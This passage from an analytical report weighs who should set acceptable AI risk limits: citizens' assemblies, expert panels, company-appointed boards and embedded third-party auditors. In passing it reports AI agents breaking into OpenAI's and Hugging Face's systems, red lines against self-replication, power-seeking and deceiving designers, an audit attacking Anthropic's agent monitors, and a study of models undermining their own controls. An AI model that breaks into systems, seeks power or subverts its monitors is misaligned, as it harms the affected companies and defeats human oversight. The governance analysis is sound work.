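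This is a good argument for having someone other than a developer set the common limit, but a weaker one for thinking that an assembly could reassure anyone that rivals were keeping to it. Members can't inspect a model, so they would have to believe the evaluators, and a government that distrusted the evaluators would have no better reason to trust the members. Choosing members by lottery makes it hard to bribe them in advance, but a state can still put pressure on those who live there. American officials might well suspect that Chinese members were not free to disagree with their government, and Chinese officials might object to the choice of experts.

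A citizens' assembly cannot compel companies to slow down, but this matters less in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to slow down as long as the others do. The assembly then only has to report publicly and credibly whether every company is keeping to the slowdown. If it reports a defection, the others will probably start racing too, though they may already be too far behind. The threat of ending the slowdown deters a company that values it, but not one that is content with a race.

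Deciding who would convene the assembly is also difficult. In an earlier design, published in Fortune (2023), Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota wanted the United Nations to commission the process, as the most likely source of legitimacy for a global body. Separate groups, including AI leaders and experts in participatory democracy, would design and run it, and former members of citizens' assemblies would help govern it. In a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang describes regional assemblies leading to a global one, with online consultation to set the agenda. But the United Nations is an organisation of governments, so having it commission the assembly might compromise the independence from governments that the 2026 proposal requires. If the United Nations did not commission it, the organisers would need another source of legitimacy.

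### Which decisions suit an assembly

A blog post from August 2026, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks that an assembly might be given. It argues that assemblies are very well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk the society will accept for the sake of those values. It also argues that they are badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, because that takes specialist knowledge and a quick answer, and because sharing the details widely could be dangerous.

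Citizens' assemblies are only partly suited to emergencies. Nobody can convene one while an AI agent is breaking into a power company's network, but an assembly could decide beforehand what officials may do in such a case, such as how long they may shut a system down. Afterwards, it could review whether officials kept to those limits. This review would be useful after near misses and smaller incidents, but not after the worst catastrophes.

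The division is sensible and matches the distinction between how likely a harm is and how much of it is acceptable. But the two questions are harder to separate in practice than the post suggests. It cites the French convention as an example of citizens applying values to a collective goal. However, the members voted on their measures without knowing whether the package would reach the 40% target. Their technical advisers had rated each measure's effect only on a rough scale from low to high, and shared the ratings days before the final vote. The government later estimated that its version of the measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target.

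A citizens' assembly on AI could make the same kind of mistake. Its members might approve a strict limit and then add a rule that permits a much higher risk, because nobody had worked out how much risk the rule would allow. While they could still change their minds, they would need to see a rough estimate of the risk under each option and how far off it could be.

### Those who were not in the room

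A citizens' assembly can resemble the public without having its permission. According to Giraudet and colleagues, the political philosopher Cristina Lafont calls these assemblies "democratic shortcuts" and objects that relying on them too heavily illegitimately bypasses the will of the broader public. Most people never voted for an assembly's members and can't vote them out. If 70 of the 100 members accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack, someone outside the assembly who rejects that risk hasn't agreed to it, even if people like them have.

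People outside the assembly may also hesitate because its members change their minds as they learn. That is the purpose of the exercise, but it means that members gradually stop resembling the people they represent. The Swiss members left with a more favourable view of AI. They may have become better informed, but an AI research centre had organised the event, and one of its professors gave the main introductory lecture. The members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who had stayed at home had no way to judge it.

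Pairing the assembly with a referendum is the most complete reply to Lafont, because everyone then gets to accept or reject its work. Ireland did this on abortion. Members of the French convention could also have asked for referendums on most of their measures, but a majority voted against it. Giraudet and colleagues found that the members had come to see the broader public as a potential obstacle to a coherent programme. The members reached consensus among themselves but won little support outside the convention, which is roughly what we would expect if Lafont is right.

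A more modest reply is that an assembly only recommends. People who lack the time to study AI risk could use its verdict as a guide, much as they might follow a trusted friend who had read the documents. Giraudet and colleagues cite research from Ireland, Canada and the United States in which similar bodies increased public support for their proposals. An advisory assembly works well if an elected government makes the final decision. If a developer makes it, the public still has no vote, and the assembly has advised a body that had no right to decide.

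An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation, and should look at the enduring publics that shape how people act together. Parties, unions and campaign groups can keep up pressure on a company for years, while an assembly usually disbands after its report. But these groups attract people who already care about an issue, so they can't show what a representative sample of the public would accept. A referendum on a global limit isn't possible, since no worldwide electorate exists. The nearest substitute would be large surveys in many countries that explained the assembly's verdict and asked people whether they would accept it. Critics could use the results to test whether the assembly still represented the wider public.

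### Who sets the agenda and chooses the experts

An assembly can be formally independent of developers but still depend on them for its information. If organisers ask only "What safeguards should a company add before release?", the members might give excellent answers without considering whether the company should release the model at all.

The French case suggests that members can resist some of this. The prime minister named the two co-chairs of the governance committee, which divided the subject into five themes and influenced the discussion considerably. The members still took the carbon tax off the agenda, and Giraudet and colleagues concluded that the members had kept their freedom of choice. But they knew a good deal about heating and driving from their own lives, and would find it much harder to notice what was missing from a briefing on AI.

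The choice of experts may matter even more. Some AI researchers think the chance of a global catastrophe is tiny, and others put it above 10%. An assembly that hears mainly from one group will probably vote in line with that group's view, and the losing side will say the evidence was one-sided. After Ireland's assembly reported, the Pro Life Campaign called it a "farce" that had "abandoned even the pretence of balance", according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. A losing side has reason to say this whether or not it is true, so the charge alone proves little. Organisers could answer it better if they let opposing camps choose some of the witnesses, allowed members to call others, and published all the evidence.

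An assembly on AI could not publish everything, because the best evidence on whether a model could help make a pathogen may include instructions for making one, and developers have commercial secrets. Members probably don't need either to judge how much danger is acceptable. But they would have to rely on other people's estimates of that danger, which should not come only from the developer. Closed discussions also make it harder for the public to follow how an assembly arrives at its final measures, as happened in France when the organisers kept group discussions and drafting confidential from the sixth session onwards to protect members from outside pressure.

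Citizens' assemblies are too slow to convene one for each new model. Ireland took about 19 months from the first meeting to the referendum, and France took 21 months from the first session to the climate law. The Swiss organisers needed only two weekends of meetings, but their task was much less demanding. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes a faster system, in which separate citizens' juries would oversee different parts of AI policy, including safety, and another jury would settle conflicts between them. It argues that such panels can reconvene quickly. Even so, an assembly is better suited to setting a limit that lasts several years, with meetings in between to revise it, than to judging individual releases.

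The cost is more manageable. The French convention cost €6.7 million, or about €45,000 per member, which is expensive for a campaign group but small for a company that spends billions on computing. However, the organisations most able to pay are the ones whose conduct is in question. A developer could put the money into a fund it doesn't control, or several governments and foundations could share the cost. The EPFL AI Center itself and a foundation funded the Swiss assembly.

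A global assembly raises harder questions. The European Union has shown that assemblies can work across borders and languages, with about 2,000 randomly chosen people taking part in ten panels. If an assembly of 1,000 people matched the world's population, about 40 members would come from the United States, about 170 from China and one from Switzerland. This is fair to the people who would bear the risk, but it may not persuade Congress. Giving Americans more seats to win its support would give some people's lives more weight than others'. Organisers would also have to find people with no phone or fixed address.

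### What a usable verdict would look like

A developer or regulator can't apply a statement that AI should be safe. It could apply a number, and an assembly could choose one without everybody agreeing on it. Each member would mark the highest yearly chance of a stated harm that they would accept for stated benefits. For the invented biology model and an attack that kills at least a thousand people, the ballots of 100 members might come out like this:

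| Highest yearly chance a member accepts | Members choosing it | Members who would accept this level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 35 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 75 |
| 1 in a million | 25 | 100 |

A limit of 1 in 100,000 would pass under either a simple majority or a two-thirds rule, but requiring 80% support would make the limit ten times stricter. Organisers should therefore fix the voting rule before anyone sees the ballots. The ballot should also let members refuse any risk at all, even though that would mean giving up the medicines.

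Comparisons with other hazards are easier to discuss. Members might say that AI should add no more than 1% to the existing chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. Specialists could turn this into a probability, but they would first have to agree on the existing chance. The hazard used for comparison has to endanger as many people as the AI risk does.

A third kind of verdict is a list of forbidden outcomes, such as a model copying itself beyond its developer's control. Developers can use the list to decide which harms to count, and people who can't agree on a number may still agree on the list. But someone still has to set a maximum acceptable probability for each outcome.

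An assembly may be best suited to setting conditions for a release. Members could require that evaluators the developer didn't choose check the risk estimate first, or that people in poor countries be able to afford the resulting medicines. They could also tell developers to act on the highest credible estimate when experts disagree. Such conditions are specific enough that outsiders can notice when a company ignores one, and the French government responded better to detailed recommendations than to vague ones.

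The most useful verdict would probably include a number, a short list of harms and a few conditions, along with the size of each majority and the dissenters' reasons. Specialists would still have to turn the verdict into thresholds for particular models.

### How an assembly does on the five tests

An assembly's authority depends a lot on who convenes it. Parliament gave the Irish assembly its task, and voters decided whether to accept the main result. If an AI developer gave the task to a similar group, the group would represent the public fairly well, but only the developer would have appointed it. This would still be clearly better than the developer setting the limit alone. A national assembly also can't approve a risk on behalf of people in other countries, and no global assembly yet has a recognised mandate on AI risk.

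Assemblies can be more independent than most bodies. Members have no careers in the industry to protect and don't need to seek re-election, and a developer doesn't know in advance whom to lobby. The organisers are easier to influence, so the rules on funding, experts and the agenda matter as much as the lottery that selects members.

Assembly members are competent to judge trade-offs after a few weekends of meetings, but not to check a risk model. They can at least ask specialists how confident they are and what would change their minds. A written verdict with minority opinions would mostly pass the test on public reasons. It could be revised only if the assembly met again, and few do.

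An assembly's weakest point is its power to bind a developer. The French president promised to pass on all of the assembly's proposals but rejected three, and private companies have made no such promise. As with a poll, a developer could promise beforehand to treat the assembly's number as a ceiling and to loosen it only with the approval of a new assembly chosen in the same way. Otherwise, it could loosen the limit once the assembly had disbanded.

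## Could a panel of independent experts set the limit?

An expert panel has roughly the opposite strengths to a citizens' assembly. Its members can check a risk model, but nobody chose them to speak for the public. Geneticists set limits on their own work in the 1970s before any regulator did. Two international bodies now assess the risks of AI, but neither can recommend a risk tolerance.

### What expertise can settle

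For the hypothetical biology model, specialists could estimate how many groups attempt an attack each year, which laboratory steps the model makes easier, what share of attempts its safeguards would stop, and how wrong each estimate might be. Two virologists could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the medicines were worth the risk.

Value choices can also look like statistical ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to check a model against a limit on uplift, the extra help it gives a user. Evaluators can compare the limit with their average estimate or with the top of the plausible range. If the limit is 20 percentage points and the average estimate is 10, with a range from 2 to 25, the model passes the first check and fails the second. The paper advises testing a larger sample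 when the range overlaps the limit. That would help, but if the range still overlapped, choosing between the two checks would still be a value choice.

Severity raises a similar problem. Raman and colleagues point out that a rich country might be able to cope with damage to its infrastructure that would be a catastrophe elsewhere. An engineer can estimate the damage, but the people who would live with it know more about how bad it would be.

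### Asilomar, 1975

By 1973 biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, and laboratories seem to have complied.

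The following February about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They graded experiments by estimated risk and set precautions for each grade. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the participants wanted a few experiments postponed. Nobody could calculate the chance of an outbreak, so they relied on judgement.

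The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for much of the American research, issued guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after Berg's letter. A laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. The feared hazards did not appear, and NIH loosened the rules over the next few years. The guidelines never bound private companies, and bills in Congress to extend them to companies failed.

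The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. Nobody at the conference represented the laboratories' cleaners or neighbours, whom an escaped organism would probably have reached first. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private, since they alone had imposed the pause and lifted it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of the research at its universities and asked a board of residents to review it. The board heard from both sides for months, then recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions.

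Asilomar shows that experts can agree on a cautious limit within days, before anyone can measure the risk. It is weaker evidence for an independent panel because most participants were setting rules for their own field, as AI developers would be if they agreed on limits among themselves. NIH funding also gave the Asilomar rules force, whereas frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, and no single funder could cut them off.

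### Two panels with no power to recommend

The older of the two AI bodies grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a report on the science of AI safety, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that over 100 experts contributed to the second edition and had full discretion over its content. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and neither it nor the report endorses any particular policy, according to the contributors' page of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Readers should not expect specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian government's *International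 AI safety report 2026* (2025) page.

The newer body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may come from the same country or employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel covers only non-military AI. It is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs when it thinks them necessary.

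The UN panel's mandate seems to rule out recommending a tolerance, because that would be highly prescriptive. This restriction makes sense because governments that disagree about policy can still use the same evidence, but they would be slower to accept it from scientists who also told them what to do. The mandate still allows the panel to explain what a given limit would require without endorsing it. Climate scientists work this way. Governments chose the temperature goals of 1.5 and 2 degrees in the 2015 Paris Agreement, then asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to report on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming.

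The UN panel is much faster than the IPCC, whose assessments take six or seven years. On 21 September 2026 it published a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about AI agents that had broken into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems between May and July. But according to the panel's web page, the brief does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. A government that had already set a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 could not use the brief to tell whether current AI systems were within it.

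The panel is fairly independent, though not completely. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says governments broadly agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies. Yet four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. Governments disagreed about their own role. Developing countries wanted some way to guide the panel, which the Global North firmly opposed. They settled on a vague resolution that does not say how the panel should write its rules of procedure.

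Not everyone accepts the panel's authority, either. The Inquirer quotes an American official who complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and who refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. If the United States objects this strongly to a panel that can't recommend anything, it would probably object more to one that set limits for American companies.

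### Proposed limits with the numbers missing

Experts writing for themselves can be more prescriptive. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a set of red lines, which limit what a model may do or be able to do, whatever its safeguards. Under the proposal, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or act to "unduly" increase its own power. None should "substantially" help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out a cyberattack on its own that causes "serious" financial losses. The fifth red line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about the other four.

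It is impressive that scientists from rival countries agreed on this much, but their wording leaves a lot open, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. According to the UN panel, no human directed the agents' individual steps. Whether the agents crossed the red line on cyberattacks depends on how large a loss counts as serious, and the scientists had no authority to decide that.

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose more detailed limits for eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the limit when it is "substantially more useful" to a malicious user than existing sources such as the internet and technical manuals. They want "good, not perfect" limits now, with a margin of safety. For a model whose weights anyone can download, they suggest setting the limit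 perhaps halfway to human expert level, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. They also warn against comparing each model only with the last, since a series of small increases could add up to a very large one.

Still, they use their expertise to specify only the form of a limit. They define "substantial" only as more than detectable, and their examples of fully worked-out limits use letters in place of numbers. One example refers to AI that speeds up machine-learning research by y%, with a z% increase in the likelihood of losing control. They left the numbers out deliberately, because they think that regulators should set the acceptable severity of harm for society, after deliberation with many groups, and that companies can't be left to set risk tolerances alone.

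They do make one large value judgement, that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. Like Sam Altman's refusal of catastrophic risk, this rule needs a numerical limit before anyone can apply it.

### Whom the experts would choose

Experts are not especially keen on setting the limit alone. In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Most came from the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from leading institutions. Of the 166 who took part, about 127 answered the question on who should set thresholds.

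| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

The second row is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended earlier in 2024, and Schuett co-wrote both papers. The last row is the only popular option, but it describes a negotiation among interested groups, including developers. Respondents also agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. They didn't say how a panel that included developers would avoid this.

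Respondents only mildly supported basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, which scored 0.63, about the same as borrowing limits from other industries or weighing costs against benefits. The average was exactly zero on whether a company should be barred from releasing a model that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because respondents thought current risk estimates were too unreliable. They wanted input from academic institutions (1.43) much more than from the public (0.66), as might be expected from a sample with so many researchers. Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than authoritative, and acknowledge that the survey never asked whether thresholds were a good idea.

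*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a second survey, asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures. One was a set of red lines, chosen by a third party, that would trigger an immediate halt to development or deployment. Between 51% and 78% agreed that this would effectively reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. Raman and colleagues cite the result as showing that these experts saw a need for third parties to set the limits, but the experts were asked whether the measure would work, not who has the right to choose the limits. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it, neither of which would be true of a red line set by a third party before regulation exists.

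### One break-in, two readings

Experts disagree too widely about the chance of catastrophe for a panel to resolve the disagreement by averaging their estimates. According to the UN panel's brief, some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists.

The reaction to that brief shows how deep the disagreement is. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, now the panel's co-chair, says researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio thinks all three came together that summer in a real system. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) blame the same break-in on a company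 that built and tested its system carelessly. They think the agents did what they were built to do, and that holding the company liable would be a better remedy than treating the model as a technical mystery.

They are somewhat unfair to the panel, whose press release gives neglected cybersecurity as the default interpretation and the immediate lesson. But the two sides would want very different limits. If carelessness is the whole problem, a careful company could build much more capable agents without much more danger. If training can give agents goals of their own, as the panel fears, even a careful company's agents become riskier as they become more capable, and liability comes too late for a harm no company could pay for.

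In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a related complaint about the panel's first report, published in July. Salvaggio argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that this apparent neutrality is itself political. A panel can influence a risk tolerance through its choice of which facts to report, even if it never mentions the tolerance.

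If a panel whose members disagreed this much had to produce a number, whoever appointed them and chose the formula for combining their estimates would have more influence over the result than any experiment. Suppose five of nine members put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million and the other four put it at 1 in 10. The median is 1 in a million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 22, and the geometric mean, which forecasters often use for estimates that differ this much, is about 1 in 6,000. If one of the five retires and is replaced by someone who agrees with the four, the median jumps to 1 in 10 without any new evidence.

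This weakens a panel's authority to declare that a limit has been met. It does less to weaken findings on narrower questions that experts can test, such as whether novices can complete a laboratory protocol with a model's help. A panel could also publish each member's estimate and reasons, and leave the decision about how cautious to be to someone with more right to make it.

### Overseers whom the company appoints

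Some developers have given outsiders or board members a formal role in safety. These overseers have powers that the UN panel lacks, but those powers come from the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, was designed to elect a growing share of the company's board, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the board approved changes to the framework after consulting the Trust. So the trustees can influence the risk tolerance by choosing the people who approve it, but they don't set it. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

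OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company deals with its concerns. Sam Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024 but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's authority a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. This gives the committee a little public backing, but its members are still OpenAI directors. The power to delay releases also would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during training and evaluation.

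Meta's Oversight Board has the longest record. It began hearing appeals in 2020 about which posts the company should remove, and it is funded by a trust whose money Meta can't take back. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless complying would break the law, but its policy advice does not. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected to an indefinite penalty and told the company to choose a proportionate one. Facebook then set the suspension at two years. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily.

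So a company can accept binding rulings on particular cases while keeping control of the rules. For AI risk, control of the rules matters more than the rulings, because an overseer who could block any model above the risk threshold would offer little protection if the developer could raise the threshold the following week.

### What gives experts the right to decide

The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that people have a right to decide because they know more. The public can't vote out a panel of experts, just as it can't vote out a citizens' assembly, and it can't easily tell when the experts' own values have influenced their advice. People who have spent their careers on AI may value progress in it more than others do, or fear it more. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, about two-thirds of the respondents who gave their location lived in the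 United States, Britain, France or Canada.

One reply is that experts might take a smaller role, setting a provisional ceiling on risk where a mistake would be irreversible. The ceiling would hold until a body with a better claim to decide took over. In its first report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an evidence dilemma that supports this approach: by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act on it. Asilomar is an encouraging example, since its participants began with strict limits and NIH relaxed them as evidence came in.

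The reply works only if the ceiling is limited in scope. Because its legitimacy would be provisional, the panel should only tighten the risk limits a developer has already set for itself, and someone else should define beforehand which harms count as irreversible. Otherwise a worried panel could stop nearly any frontier model by imagining a way it could cause extinction.

Deciding when the ceiling should end is harder. A developer can wait out a ceiling that lapses after a year, but one that never lapses lets the experts set the limit indefinitely. A better arrangement would keep the ceiling in place but oblige a legislature or a citizens' assembly to review it by a fixed date.

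The panel's voting rule also matters. Under a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, the imagined panel of nine would approve the model by majority vote, five to four, but would block it if any three members could hold back a model. Choosing between these rules is a value judgement too, so the experts shouldn't make it.

### Applying the five tests

| Body | Authorisation | Independence | Competence | Public reasons | Power to bind |
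|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar scientists | None from the public | Weak, since they judged their own field | Strong on the biology | A published statement, which NIH later revised | Only through NIH's funding |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments asked for evidence, not a limit | Good, since the writers controlled the content | Strong | Strong | None |
| UN scientific panel | Governments appointed it, but not to set a limit | Good, apart from four members at technology companies | Strong, but divided on catastrophe | Strong | None |
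| Anthropic's Trust | None from the public | Partial | Depends on the trustees | Weak | Through board seats |
| OpenAI's committee | Slight, through two attorneys general | Weak, since members are directors | Depends on the members | Weak | Can delay a release |

The UN panel comes closest to having authorisation, because the General Assembly represents nearly every country. But many of those governments are not democracies, and the Assembly asked the panel only for evidence. It would have to change the panel's mandate if it wanted the panel to propose a limit. The Assembly is due to review the panel's terms in the session that begins in September 2027. Even if the panel did propose a limit, the Assembly could not compel an American or Chinese developer to respect it.

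## What can third-party auditors add?

Third-party auditors are outside organisations that check a developer's models, its claims about risk or its compliance with its own commitments. Unlike a citizens' assembly or the UN panel, they can sometimes go into a developer's offices and check whether it is keeping to its limit. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring some of them in as embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access that is meant to be close to an employee's. But auditors have no special claim to choose the limits they check.

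### Three jobs that need a standard

An auditor might test a model, check a developer's argument that the model is safe, or check that the developer kept its promises.

To test the hypothetical biology model, an auditor could give it to novices and count how many laboratory steps they get right. Whether that count is a pass depends on the capability threshold. If the developer has set the threshold at 80%, an auditor who thinks 50% would be safer can object but cannot change it. Auditors can also test safeguards. A staff member at the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

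Third-party auditors can check whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR based its agreement mostly on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests.

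Auditors can check whether a company has kept the promises in its safety framework. This is simple if the company promised to install a particular safeguard before release, but much harder if it promised that a model would not make an attack "significantly" more likely, because the auditor then has to decide what the company meant.

All three jobs need a standard, and today the developer usually writes it. Even when METR reviews a risk argument, its review uses "very low" no more precisely than Anthropic's report does, so the two organisations may mean the same level of risk or levels that differ by a factor of ten.

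### What an auditor's signature means

Financial audits show how verification can make a limit credible without making it legitimate. An auditor who signs a company's accounts confirms that they fairly report what the company owns and owes. If the accounts show $50 billion of debt, lenders can rely on that figure. But the signature doesn't mean borrowing so much was wise, or that the directors were entitled to do it.

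Suppose the biology developer keeps its tolerance at 1 in 10,000 a year, and an auditor confirms that the best estimate of the risk is 1 in 20,000. Outsiders then have good reason to believe the company is within its limit. But if the company loosens the limit to 1 in 100 next year, the auditor can honestly confirm that it is within that limit too. The audits would give the people at risk more information about the danger the company was imposing on them, but no more say in it.

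Verification is still worth a lot, because nobody can rely on a limit they can't check, whoever chose it.

The comparison with financial auditing also makes AI auditing seem stronger than it is. Financial auditors judge accounts against standards that the company didn't write, and a listed company can't opt out of an audit. AI developers choose whether to be audited and what to show the auditor.

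### From a September essay to six desks

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Amodei was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, which he defined as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He warned that it "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

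A company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have done the same. Amodei therefore wanted every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. The evaluators would verify that a company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them.

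The essay cites a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this passage and rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. This objection is correct and important, since a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test models and their safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

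Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. By then, Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessment teams do. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it alone decides which information falls within them.

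### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI acted on Altman's pledge two months later, on 16 November, when it announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover dispute resolution, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

Each project has a fairly narrow subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such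 as deception and manipulation.

These are useful questions, but Altman had promised more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The pilot may still come closer to what Altman described, but the episode shows how easily a company can narrow a voluntary promise when nobody else has a right to hold it to the original wording.

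### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 12 August, a month before the pledges, METR began an audit at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research there. If it is, each model could help build the next one sooner, leaving regulators and the public less time to react.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on staffing, computing power, AI use and the test scores of unreleased Anthropic models. It did not try those models itself.

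Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that is easy to grade. The company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

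The public part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

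METR therefore relied on more than benchmarks to settle on a figure of about two. It can't show readers much of the other evidence because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts.

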